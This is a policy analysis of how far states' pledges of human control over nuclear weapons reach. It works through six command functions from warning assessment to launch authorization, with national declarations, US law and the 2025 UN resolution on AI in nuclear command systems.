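# Which nuclear command functions a state should declare human-only

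## What are the six functions, and what would "human-only" mean for each?

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and several have publicly promised that humans will keep control of those weapons as artificial intelligence (AI) spreads through their armed forces. Such a promise is a human-control declaration. In the best-known one, from November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

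The practical difficulty is that "humans will control nuclear weapons" can cover one act or a long chain of acts. A president who orders a launch does so because officers have reported an attack, on the strength of their view of who is attacking, and with a list of options that planners drew up in advance. If software did all of that and the president merely approved the result, the state could still claim to have kept a promise about "the decision". Six functions in the chain could come under a declaration:

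- warning assessment, the judgement whether a sensor alarm reflects a real attack
- attack characterization, the judgement of who is attacking, with what, on what scale and against which targets
- target selection, the choice of what nuclear weapons would strike, in peacetime plans or in a crisis
- retargeting, the assignment of weapons to new targets after a plan has been set
- force dispersal, the movement of bombers, mobile missiles or submarines away from their bases so that they survive an attack
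- launch authorization, the decision to use nuclear weapons and its issue as a valid order

A function is human-only if no machine may complete it without a human decision. Software may still sort the data and propose an answer. Under a stricter "AI-free" rule, AI may not even advise.

### Where the six functions sit in US doctrine

The United States publishes the fullest account of how it commands its nuclear forces, and most writers use its terms. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the U.S. Department of Defense's nuclear handbook, defines nuclear command and control (NC2) as the President's exercise of authority and direction over nuclear weapon operations. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, command posts, aircraft, radios, codes, procedures and trained people the President uses to do this. John Shanahan, a retired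 Air Force general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, calls NC2 the ways and NC3 the means in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025).

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on NC3 cites an estimate of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. According to Shanahan, the Air Force alone owns more than 100, and official descriptions leave out a "staggering number" of ordinary military networks and sensors that feed into these systems or could do so. A state could therefore have humans make every NC2 decision and still use AI throughout its NC3, so promising to keep the decisions human is different from promising to keep AI out of the systems.

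US doctrine divides NC2 into five functions: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. Shanahan and the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Operations* (2020) both list them. The six functions above do not map one to one onto these five.

Situation monitoring means collecting, assessing and passing on information about forces, possible targets and world events. It includes warning assessment and attack characterization. Planning means developing and changing the plans for using nuclear weapons, so it includes target selection. Retargeting also starts in planning, as "adaptive planning", which U.S. Air Force doctrine describes as the way to strike emerging, mobile or previously unknown targets as a conflict develops. But the new assignment then has to reach the weapon, and the same doctrine includes retargeting among the jobs of the command system's communications.

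Launch authorization also spans two functions. The President's consultation and choice are part of decision-making, while turning that choice into an order that crews will obey is part of force direction. Force direction also includes orders to terminate a strike or to destroy or disable weapons.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) places force dispersal under force management, together with training, maintenance and logistics. It records a February 2025 workshop in Washington, where 30 nuclear and AI specialists agreed that maintenance and force management were low-risk areas for AI. They seem to have been thinking of spare parts and repair schedules. But force management also includes ordering bombers away from their bases in a crisis, which they probably would not have rated as low-risk.

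### From sensor to launch crew

Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) fired from Russia would reach the United States in 30 minutes or less, The Japan Times (2017) reported in an article that drew on Bruce Blair, a former US launch officer who became a disarmament scholar at Princeton.

Infrared satellites detect the heat of the missiles' engines in the first minutes of flight. A 2011 instruction of US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of US nuclear forces, describes some of what happens next. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained the instruction. Hayes (2026) summarizes it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* and warns that later orders may have replaced it. The instruction divides the work into three roles. In "detection", equipment and operators pick out a launch from background noise such as the aurora or sun glare. "Discrimination" is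 the analysis of the missile's heading and location to tell whether it threatens the United States or its interests. "Notification" sends the result to command centres, stating who, what, when and where. Attack characterization thus begins almost as soon as the alarm does, well before anyone has settled whether the alarm is real.

The warning centres then look for a second, independent source. The U.S. Department of Defense describes four steps: surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment. Correlation combines the sensor data with intelligence. In the warning step, staff read automated displays and confirm them in voice calls to the sensor sites. For the highest confidence, the centres want two sources that work on different physical principles, usually an infrared satellite and a radar. The radar takes longer because it cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. The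 first US early-warning radars gave about fifteen minutes' notice of an attack, according to the National Security Archive. Satellites lengthened the warning from the early 1970s.

Warning assessment ends with the commander of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian aerospace defence command, who judges whether the warning is valid. The assessment then goes by emergency conference call to the President, the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Force dispersal can begin at about this point, so aircraft could be in the air before the President has decided anything. The 2011 instruction, as Hayes quotes it, lists "force survival" among the purposes of warning information, and one of the Pentagon's E-4B flying command posts is always ready to take off within minutes.

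The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on command and control estimates that the President then has less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Blair put the figure at ten minutes at most. Almost no target selection takes place in that time, because the President picks from options prepared earlier, in peacetime. Retargeting would come later, if the conflict continued and the plan no longer fitted it.

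The order travels through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs to the combatant commanders and then the forces, as a coded emergency action message. Cryptographic equipment helps the crews authenticate it. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* describes the last steps for the Minuteman II, an older ICBM. The crew heard an alarm and then a coded message over loudspeakers, verified the message and unlocked a small red safe. The launch sequence took less than five minutes. A 1975 RAND study put the time from the President's decision until the missiles reached high altitude at "about seven minutes", according to a National Security Archive document collection (2019).

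These figures come from different decades and no official timeline combines them, but they are consistent. If the enemy missiles fly for 30 minutes and the US missiles need seven to get clear, the President must decide by about minute 23. If radar confirmation arrives around minute 15, about eight minutes remain for the NORAD assessment, the conference call and the decision. Warning assessment and launch authorization share this time, so each minute that software saves in assessment leaves another minute for authorization. A missile from a submarine near the coast would arrive sooner, leaving less time for every step.

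The time pressure exists only if the President wants to fire the ICBMs before enemy warheads can destroy them. This posture is called launch on warning or, as in NTI's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* (2016), launch under attack. The United States keeps the option open. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a force always ready to launch promptly on warning if the President authorizes it, a policy that has not changed since the Cold War. Shanahan points out that in other situations leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate.

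The six functions are general enough to describe any arsenal, but the sequence above, with its times and officers, is American. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, a European Leadership Network study comparing the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, found little public information on AI in the nuclear systems of the other four. Early-warning systems also differ from state to state. A state that has no warning satellites, or that plans to retaliate only after absorbing an attack, may have no step that corresponds to the NORAD commander's few minutes of judgement.

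### Four grades of human role

"Human control" can describe several working arrangements. It helps to separate four, each of which has a nuclear example.

The strictest meaning of "human-only" is AI-free. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, proposes this standard for target selection and retargeting in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He would bar AI-assisted software from choosing targets in nuclear war plans and from "adaptive nuclear targeting" if nuclear weapons are used in a conflict.

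In the next grade, a human decides with machine advice. The 2011 Strategic Command instruction gives a modest example from regional missile warning, which covers shorter-range missiles that threaten US forces abroad. An operator had to take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, before a missile report could leave the warning site.

A human may also just supervise the machine, with the power to stop it. The same instruction allowed for a sensor system to release a notification by itself. Staff who found a report was false had to send a cancellation at once, and if a fault kept producing errors, they could shut off the dissemination equipment.

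Some functions already include fully automated steps that nobody objects to. Warning data travel to the correlation centre by a fast path and a slower, more survivable one, and a processor deletes the second copy of each message without an officer's approval. Closer to the launch itself, Saltini found Russian experts who see a possible use for AI in "semi-automatic launch order transmission". This would partly automate sending an order, but not deciding to give one.

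Military writers say a human is "in the loop" if the process waits for a human decision, "on the loop" if it continues unless a human intervenes, and "out of the loop" if it is fully automated. A human-only rule accepts the AI-free grade and the grade in which a human decides with machine advice. It excludes supervision alone, because a machine that proceeds when the supervisor does nothing has completed the function without a human decision. Governments can endorse keeping humans "in the loop" without specifying which loop they mean. Saltini found that all five states endorse the principle but that it is unclear how far their interpretations overlap, and Kimball considers it necessary but insufficient.

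Grades can also change between peacetime and a crisis. The two-action rule applied in peacetime, but in a crisis or war the site commander could reduce it to a single action. The operator would still be in the loop, but a mistaken report could get through more easily, just when it would do the most harm. This is tolerated in regional warning, where speed comes first and more false reports are accepted. But the same satellites also serve strategic warning, where the instruction leaves "little room for error".

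A second complication is that software which classes a signal as solar glare has, in effect, assessed a warning and dismissed it, and no human may ever see the signal. Nobody could review every signal that an infrared satellite rejects. A workable human-only rule for warning assessment therefore has to apply to the positive judgement that an attack is under way, and leave the filtering to machines while people set and test the thresholds. The 2011 instruction treats that threshold as adjustable: operators can trade missed launches against spurious reports, but they can never eliminate spurious reports.

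With these points settled, the rule reads as follows for each function.

| Function | Place in US doctrine | What a human must decide | What machines may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning assessment | Situation monitoring | That the alarm reflects a real attack | Detect, filter and correlate signals |
| Attack characterization | Situation monitoring | Who is attacking, on what scale and against what | Compute trajectories and impact areas |
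| Target selection | Planning | Which targets enter a plan or an option | Search imagery, estimate damage, propose targets |
| Retargeting | Planning, then force direction | Each new assignment, before it reaches the weapon | Propose assignments and check that they are feasible |
| Force dispersal | Force management | Whether and when forces leave their bases | Track readiness, propose routes and timing |
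| Launch authorization | Decision-making, then force direction | Whether to use nuclear weapons, and the issue of the order | Display options, encrypt and carry the order |

An AI-free rule would empty much of the last column. How much depends on what counts as AI.

### Fixed rules and machine learning

During the Cold War, Saltini recounts, both superpowers automated parts of early warning, missile targeting and guidance, and the logistical planning for launch orders, partly to give officials more time to think. Both learned that the warning systems were prone to false alarms, and they kept people in place to check the output.

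Those programs followed fixed if-then rules that people wrote. The arithmetic of nuclear planning is similar. The U.S. Department of Defense calculates the probability that a weapon arrives by multiplying the probabilities that it works, that it survives an enemy strike before launch and that it gets through the defences. Multiplying the result by the probability of sufficient damage gives the "damage expectancy". With invented values of 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8, the damage expectancy is about 0.65. The inputs may be poor, but an officer who doubts the answer can redo the calculation by hand and see which input affects it most.

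Machine learning, by contrast, fits a program to a large body of examples, and nobody writes down the rule the program ends up using. A model may find missile launchers in satellite photographs better than any list of instructions could, but even its builders may be unable to explain a particular answer. It can also fail when conditions differ from those in its training data. This is a problem for nuclear attack, because real examples hardly exist and developers would have to train on synthetic ones. Generative models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, are also machine learning models, but they produce text or images instead of a classification.

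Saltini considers the old rule-based systems and today's deep learning so different that comparing them is unhelpful. The difference hardly matters for a human-only rule, which bars any machine from completing the function alone, but it determines what an AI-free rule prohibits. If "AI" includes fixed-rule programs, an AI-free warning system would have to give up software it has relied on for decades. If "AI" means only machine learning, the system could keep that software but could not use machine learning.

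### What AI is already in use

Three public statements about AI in US nuclear forces seem to conflict. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was "no evidence" that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal NC2 decision-making. Three months earlier, the Federation of American Scientists had published its workshop's finding that AI was already part of NC2 and NC3, mainly in early warning and signals processing. In March 2026 the head of Strategic Command, Richard Correll, told a House committee in written testimony, quoted by Kimball, that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission".

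Much of the conflict comes from how "AI" is defined. The workshop used a US government commission's broad definition, under which AI is a computer's ability to do tasks that have traditionally required human intelligence. A rule-based program that merges warning data meets this definition. Where the Federation's report is specific about American practice, it describes "classic AI", meaning programmed rules, that fuses data from several command centres for early warning. It says the US government is "likely exploring" machine learning for these systems, and that it is unclear whether generative AI is under consideration. But a background paper in the same report says that "AI" in NC3 generally refers to machine learning, as opposed to rule-based systems. Under that narrower definition, the data fusion example would not count as AI, and the workshop and Shanahan would disagree much less.

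The rest of the difference is largely about where NC3 ends. Shanahan's sentence concerns direct integration. He goes on to call indirect integration, through intelligence, conventional weapons and other neighbouring systems, "all but certain", and warns that nuclear decision-makers may not know that AI has shaped what they see. Correll's testimony concerned the mission of a whole command. It tied AI to the analysis of "vast data streams" and referred to building an "AI-first" workforce. Analysts at Strategic Command could use machine learning every day even if the certified warning chain contained no learned models. This separation may not last long. According to Kimball, the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems. A model that now serves only conventional forces could then become part of NC3 without anyone having decided to put it there.

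Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement. The Federation's background paper also reports that US forces have for years used "narrow AI tools" for signals intelligence and early warning, both outside and within NC3, but it does not specify whether those tools learn from data. Shanahan quotes Correll's predecessor, Anthony Cotton, who told the Senate in March 2025 that Strategic Command "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate decision-making", with AI subordinate to human authority. That is hard to reconcile with the absence of any intent, unless decision-making at the command falls outside the formal procedures Shanahan had in mind. Shanahan's assessment also predates Correll's testimony by six months. But workshop participants heard that much of the US system is too old to run modern AI in operations, which makes a large hidden deployment unlikely as of early 2025.

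The public record on other states mostly shows interest in AI rather than use of it. Saltini found French, British and Chinese sources that discuss AI for early warning, targeting and planning. Russian experts described AI as already in use to guard fixed and mobile installations, protect patrol routes and support the daily management of forces. None of these sources describes a machine that decides on nuclear use. The better-documented uses, sorting signals and monitoring forces, come before that decision. A launch-only pledge, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, would not restrict them.

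## What have governments already promised, and in what words?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in some form, to keep humans in control. The Arms Control Association's July 2026 factsheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their wording but has no entry for Israel or North Korea.

Most of the promises are one sentence long, so their meaning depends largely on what each government applied the words "human control" to. Some applied them to a single decision, some to the actions before and after it, and some to nuclear weapons in general. Several of the promises come from papers written for the review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France.

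| Text | Who made it | What stays under human control | Do the key words mention AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | Britain | "Our nuclear weapons" | Yes |
| NPT working paper, August 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | No |
| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | United States | The same actions, for presidential decisions to start or end nuclear use | No |
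| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | Many states, including the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan | The same actions as in the 2022 working paper | No, but the whole document concerns military AI |
| Biden-Xi affirmation, November 2024 | United States, China | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | No, but the leaders were discussing military AI |
| Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 | US Congress | "Positive human actions" that carry out the President's decisions | Yes |
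| Submission to the UN, 2025 | Pakistan | "Nuclear weapons employment decisions" | No |
| Arms control white paper, November 2025 | China | "All relevant weapons systems" | No |
| Speech to the Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | India | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | No |
| NPT report, May 2026 | United States | "Informing and executing" the President's decisions | No |
| NPT report, 2026 | Russia | "The field of nuclear weapons" | No |

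Only section 1638 is law. The rest are political statements that a later government could drop without breaking a treaty. None of them is a functional list, meaning a declaration that names several functions and states the human role in each.

### Control over the decision

The Biden-Xi affirmation is the clearest launch-only pledge, though its literal wording covers slightly less than launch authorization. The two presidents "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not mention issuing the order, the crews who receive it, or a later decision to stop a strike. Nor did they mention anything before the decision, from the warning to the list of options.

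The sentence has no "only" in it either. A US government commission on AI had recommended stronger wording in 2021, asking that states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Control over a decision could mean the same thing, but it could also describe a leader who lets a machine choose and keeps the power to overrule it.

The affirmation came from one meeting between two leaders, one of whom left office two months later. The Arms Control Association lists no later joint text from Washington and Beijing. It also found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to apply the principle.

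India's promise looks similar but covers more decisions. Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating body in Geneva, that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". He used the plural and did not limit the promise to decisions to use the weapons, so his words also cover choosing a target or ordering mobile missiles out of their garrisons. Three months earlier, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an Indian delegate had said more narrowly that humans would take decisions to use nuclear weapons. India may have meant to widen its promise, or Misri may just have used a looser phrase for the same policy. Until India explains the difference, other states can safely assume only that the promise covers the decision to launch.

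Pakistan's wording also concerns decisions on use, but it adds the word "meaningful". In its submission to the UN, Pakistan noted that some states had committed themselves to "meaningful human control" over these decisions, said it supports this principle, and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. "Meaningful" ought to exclude a leader who approves whatever appears on the screen, but Pakistan did not define the word. It also did not state in that sentence what its own forces do, and supporting a principle is a weaker commitment than describing a rule already in force.

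### Control over carrying the decision out

Section 1638 addresses how a decision to use nuclear weapons is carried out, which the Biden-Xi affirmation does not cover. Congress made it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the existing principle that people must take "positive human actions" to carry out the President's decisions on nuclear use. The same sentence also covers the functioning of weapon systems and the validation of communications from command authorities. Validation confirms that an order comes from someone entitled to give it, so it too is part of launch authorization.

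"Positive" is the most useful word in the provision. A positive action is something a person has to do, such as authenticating a message or turning a key, so supervision alone would not satisfy it. On this point section 1638 is more exact than any of the diplomatic texts, because "human control" could mean only supervision.

The provision is much less exact about the rest of the chain. It reasonably assumes that the President decides, but it does not cover the warning, the characterization of the attack or the options the President chooses from. Its legal force is also modest, because "should not" expresses a policy and the sentence does not bar any programme or cut off any money.

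Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2023, but Congress did not pass it. The bill would have denied federal funds for any autonomous weapon system without meaningful human control that launches a nuclear weapon, or that selects or engages targets for the purpose of launching one. The second clause covers target selection, which no US law or declared policy mentions. But the bill concerned weapon systems, and a planning program that proposes targets years in advance is probably not one. The bill might therefore have covered a missile that chooses its own target but not the software that draws up the target list.

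### Control over informing and executing

The broadest specific wording comes from a joint working paper for the August 2022 NPT review conference. In it, the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain "human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use.

"Informing" covers the work that comes before the decision, including warning assessment, attack characterization, and target selection, at least when planners prepare options for a leader in a crisis. A target list compiled in peacetime less obviously "informs" a decision that may never come, although the President's options are built from it. "Executing" covers issuing the order and the work of the launch crews, and would also cover retargeting once a strike had begun.

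Neither word clearly covers force dispersal. Sending bombers away from their bases does not give the President information, and it does not carry out a decision to use them, since it normally comes before any such decision and may never lead to one. A government that wanted to make dispersal human-only would have to name it explicitly.

Two other words weaken the promise. The formula applies only to "critical" actions, and each state decides for itself which actions are critical. It also pairs "control" with "involvement". If a state must provide both, "involvement" adds nothing, but a government under pressure could claim to have kept the promise by pointing to a person who was involved in an action without controlling it.

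Later that year the Biden administration adapted the sentence for its Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out a US administration's nuclear policy. It promised a human "in the loop" instead of human control and involvement, and specified decisions by the President to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. The 2022 working paper may include termination under "employment", but only the US text explicitly extends the promise to ending a nuclear exchange.

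The phrase "in the loop" is also hard to interpret. The Arms Control Association traces the US definition to 2012, when the Department of Defense applied it to weapon systems that require "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". That definition works for a gun or a missile battery. But an officer who judges whether a radar track is real does not engage a target, so the definition leaves unclear what the "informing" half of the promise requires.

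In February 2023 the US State Department put the sentence into the first version of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding guidelines for other governments to endorse. The version it opened for endorsement that November contained no sentence about nuclear weapons. The United States accepted the same words again ten months later, so it had not given up the policy. The sentence may have made the declaration harder to sign for states that did not want to endorse anything about nuclear weapons, but this is only a guess.

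The "informing and executing" wording next appeared in the "Blueprint for Action", adopted at a September 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul. The blueprint called it "especially crucial" to maintain human control and involvement in the actions that the 2022 paper had described. Pakistan endorsed it, so four of the nine nuclear-armed states have now accepted this wording. Pakistan's commitments are therefore broader than its own submission to the UN suggests. China did not endorse the blueprint, as GZERO Media reported in *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024).

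Two months later Xi agreed to the shorter sentence with Biden. China may have objected to "informing" but been willing to accept a promise about the decision alone. Or it may have disliked the earlier forum, a summit hosted by South Korea, and preferred a bilateral statement. Either way, the decision to use nuclear weapons is the only command function that both the United States and China have specifically agreed to keep under human control.

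The Trump administration made the newest version of the US promise in its national report for the 2026 review conference. It undertook to keep a human "in the loop", "in all cases", for "informing and executing the President's decisions to initiate or terminate" nuclear use. The Arms Control Association treats this as a reaffirmation of the 2022 policy, and in substance it probably is. But the new version omits the words "all actions critical to". This could make the promise wider, because it is no longer limited to critical actions. It could also make it narrower, because the old text required a human for every critical action, whereas the new one can be read as requiring a human somewhere in the process of informing the President. The wording doesn't settle which reading is right, and a state that wanted to hold Washington to the 2022 standard would do well to ask.

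### Control over the weapons in general

Other promises are broad and don't name specific functions. The plainest is in Britain's defence AI strategy of June 2022, in which the government promised to ensure "human political control of our nuclear weapons" "at all times", regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. "Political" places control with the elected leadership rather than an operator at a console. "At all times" matters because military procedures may be relaxed in a crisis, as happened with the two-action rule for US regional missile warning. However, the promise allows AI anywhere in the system as long as political control remains. Britain signed the "informing and executing" paper two months later, and that text is the better guide to what it has promised.

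China's white paper of November 2025 covers more than nuclear forces. It calls for "human beings" to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control, in order "to prevent unauthorized actions". The first clause does not make any function human-only, because a commander can be held responsible even for a system that acted without the commander's approval. The second clause is stronger, but "relevant" is as open to interpretation as "critical" in the Western text. The stated purpose concerns weapons that act without authority, not the quality of the information on which an authorized leader acts.

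Russia reported to the 2026 NPT conference that it gives human involvement and judgment "a decisive role" in "the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by its highest military and political leaders. The English comes from an unofficial machine translation, so individual words are weak evidence of what Russia meant. A better translation would probably still describe a present practice rather than promise anything about the future, and a decisive role for people would probably still be compatible with a large role for machines. "The field of nuclear weapons" is the broadest scope in any of the national texts and includes all six functions without singling out any of them.

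### Resolution 80/23

Because governments were using so many different formulas, Mexico tried to get all UN members to agree on one. It opened consultations in July 2025, and on 1 December the General Assembly adopted the resulting text as resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). This was the Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems.

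The preamble sets out two worries. One is that AI-driven decision-making could reduce human control, distort the information leaders receive and shorten their time to respond, above all at stages such as the decision to launch. The other is the technology's own limits, including malfunction, intrusion, bias and "hallucinations" (false output that a generative model presents as fact). The Assembly then takes note of the Biden-Xi affirmation and urges "other similar explicit declarations". In a separate paragraph it notes the "informing and executing" policy, crediting it to France and Britain but not to the United States, which had helped write the 2022 paper.

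In the first of four operative paragraphs, the Assembly demands that states maintain "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons until those weapons are eliminated. The demand applies to whole systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology", so it also covers older automation that follows fixed rules, and a state cannot avoid it by defining AI narrowly.

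The second paragraph urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish national policies stating that AI-enabled command systems must remain subject to human control and oversight and must "not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The Assembly wants states to affirm these policies, put them into operation, and voluntarily inform other governments about them, "without prejudice to national security". This paragraph is narrower than the first. It calls for human control of the entire system, but the only act that the resolution specifically denies to a machine is initiating a decision on use. It does not name warning assessment, targeting or dispersal.

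The request in this paragraph is to "nuclear-weapon States", which in NPT language means the five that the treaty recognizes. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea could answer that it was not meant for them, though the demand in the first paragraph is not limited to those five.

The Assembly calls for "common understandings" and confidence-building measures in the third paragraph, and leaves these to existing disarmament bodies. The fourth paragraph put the subject on the agenda for the session that opened in September 2026. When Mexico introduced the draft, it stressed that the resolution would cost nothing and create no new mechanism, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not legally bind states, whatever their wording.

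### Why no nuclear-armed state voted for it

The First Committee, which handles disarmament for the General Assembly, approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, dates the vote to 6 November, but the Western powers gave their explanation "after the vote" on 31 October. The full Assembly adopted the draft by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

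So every state that could carry out the demand declined to support it, including several that had already promised much of what it asks. Speaking for all three Western nuclear powers, France objected in its *Explanation of vote After the vote* (2025) that the resolution did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI applications. It then repeated the three states' commitment on informing and executing nuclear decisions.

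That complaint only weakly explains the three votes against. The preamble acknowledges benefits, though mainly for verifying disarmament and not for running a nuclear force. Other governments had the same complaint and voted differently. Australia wanted more on AI's opportunities but voted in favour. Switzerland also voted in favour, though its delegate thought the text could have shown how AI might lower the risk of nuclear war. Japan, which relies on US nuclear protection, abstained, citing the balance of risks and opportunities.

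Klare connects the US vote to the Trump administration's wider hostility to international rules on AI. On the same day, the United States opposed a more general resolution on military AI, having voted for a similar one in 2024, and its delegation warned of "a global governance regime" for the technology. This hostility may well explain the American vote, but it doesn't explain the votes of Britain and France, which neither opposed the general resolution nor abstained on it. Their objection must have concerned the nuclear text in particular. Its scope may be the reason, since they had promised human control of "critical" actions and the Assembly was demanding control of entire systems, though neither government said so.

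Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argue that nuclear-armed states had a more general motive, which was to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create about their behaviour. The pattern of votes is consistent with this view, and so is the Assembly's separate vote on the agenda paragraph, which only scheduled another discussion. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* records 104 votes in favour of that paragraph, 8 against and 44 abstentions. States that objected only to a lack of balance in the text had little reason to oppose another discussion.

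Russia gave the fullest reasons. Its delegate argued that nuclear uses of AI belong in a wider discussion of strategic stability, mainly among states with nuclear weapons, and that the resolution was premature. Governments do not share a definition of AI or of human control. Without shared definitions, the delegate said, any declaration would be speculative and open to many interpretations.

Russia had already objected to the vocabulary in a submission on military AI generally, which appears in the UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025). It rejected the term "meaningful human control", along with phrases about the degree of human involvement, control suited to the context, and whether a system is predictable and explainable. It argued that such notions "generally have no legal bearing" and only politicize the discussion. Russia accepted human control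 itself but rejected any agreed standard for how much is enough.

The wording of the national promises supports the point about definitions. "Critical", "relevant", "decisive" and "meaningful" all leave the real limit to the government that uses them. But the argument goes too far if it rules out all declarations, because Russia later made one itself, centred on "human involvement and judgment". Russia's preference for talks among nuclear-armed states is also hard to reconcile with the same submission, in which it opposes discussing military AI in narrow forums that exclude most UN members.

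The submission suggests what Moscow would have to give up if it made a broader promise. It recommends "prioritizing" AI for gathering and processing information to support military decisions as one way to reduce the risks of military AI. It also recommends letting the operator monitor a system continuously and stop a mission in an emergency. The submission does not discuss nuclear command, but if Russia applied the same thinking there, it would rely on machines for much of the "informing" that the Western wording reserves for humans.

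India's explanation overlapped with Russia's and with the Western one. Its delegate said that the concepts lacked a common interpretation, that AI might improve nuclear command systems, and that states should not stigmatize a whole technology. India still affirmed that humans would decide on nuclear use, and it abstained instead of voting against. Pakistan abstained for different reasons. According to RSIS, it thought the text missed dangers from AI outside command systems and overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states run those systems and what they disclose about them. The second complaint matters for any common formula, since a state with no warning satellites cannot assign human roles in the same way as the United States. RSIS describes China's reasoning only as similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states.

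Israel and North Korea gave no reason for voting against the resolution. Both explained their votes on other nuclear resolutions in the committee, but Reaching Critical Will lists no explanation from either on this one. Neither government has made a declaration, so their votes are the only official sign of their position, and a vote against this text is poor evidence of what they think about human control.

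Supporters also had reservations. Egypt's delegate regretted that Mexico had given up much of the draft's original ambition in order to win over the nuclear-armed states, which did not support it anyway. Switzerland said the text did not address what ensuring human control involves for nuclear weapons specifically. It also abstained on the paragraph about AI's technical limits, which it said mixed general digital risks with risks specific to AI. In the plenary, 47 states abstained on that paragraph.

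States without nuclear weapons have continued to press the issue since. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended a conference in New York by calling for nuclear weapons to be kept under human control, according to *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*, a report in the Mexican newspaper Periódico Zócalo. The nuclear powers did not attend.

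## Should launch authorization be human-only?

Nearly every human-control declaration covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but launching them also requires confirming that the order came from the leader, encoding it, sending it and acting on it. Machines already do some of this work.

### What people and machines do now

The table follows the American procedure described in Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* (2025), a Federation of American Scientists report based partly on interviews with former officials.

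| Part | What people do | What machines do |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's decision | The President picks an option or orders nothing | Connect the President with advisers |
| Authentication of the leader | The President gives a code from a card, and the command centre confirms it | Generate a new code each day |
| The coded order | Command centre staff issue the order | Encrypt it as a message of about 150 characters |
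| Transmission | Nothing, once the message has gone out | Carry the message to the crews within seconds |
| Missile crews on land | Compare codes, enter the number of the strike plan, turn keys together | Aim the missiles according to the plan and fire them |
| Missile crews at sea | Four officers take part, including the captain | Prepare and fire the missiles |

Transmission is the only step that runs without any human act. The other steps leave people very different amounts of judgement. The President may choose any option or none, while a missile crew checks that the order is genuine and then carries it out.

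Strategic Command measures crews much as it measures equipment. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, examines a June 2020 instruction under which the armed services estimate how likely crews are to receive a valid order and "perform all necessary actions" within the time limit. The limit covers the time from the order's transmission to the weapon's release. A crew that refused a valid order would lower this estimate just as a broken radio would, so a planner who cared only about the estimate would have a reason to automate the crew's role.

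US safety rules would not clearly prevent software from launching nuclear weapons on a valid order. Of the four standards in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), two require the forces to prevent inadvertent launches and deliberate launches without a proper order. Software that fired only on a valid order could meet both. Section 1638 is a clearer obstacle because it calls for "positive human actions", but it is a statement of policy that a later Congress could drop.

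A pledge that humans will make "the decision" to launch would still let a state automate the crews' role. A squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five launch crews of two officers each. A state could replace all ten officers with software that authenticates the launch order and fires the missiles, and still truthfully claim that a human had made the decision.

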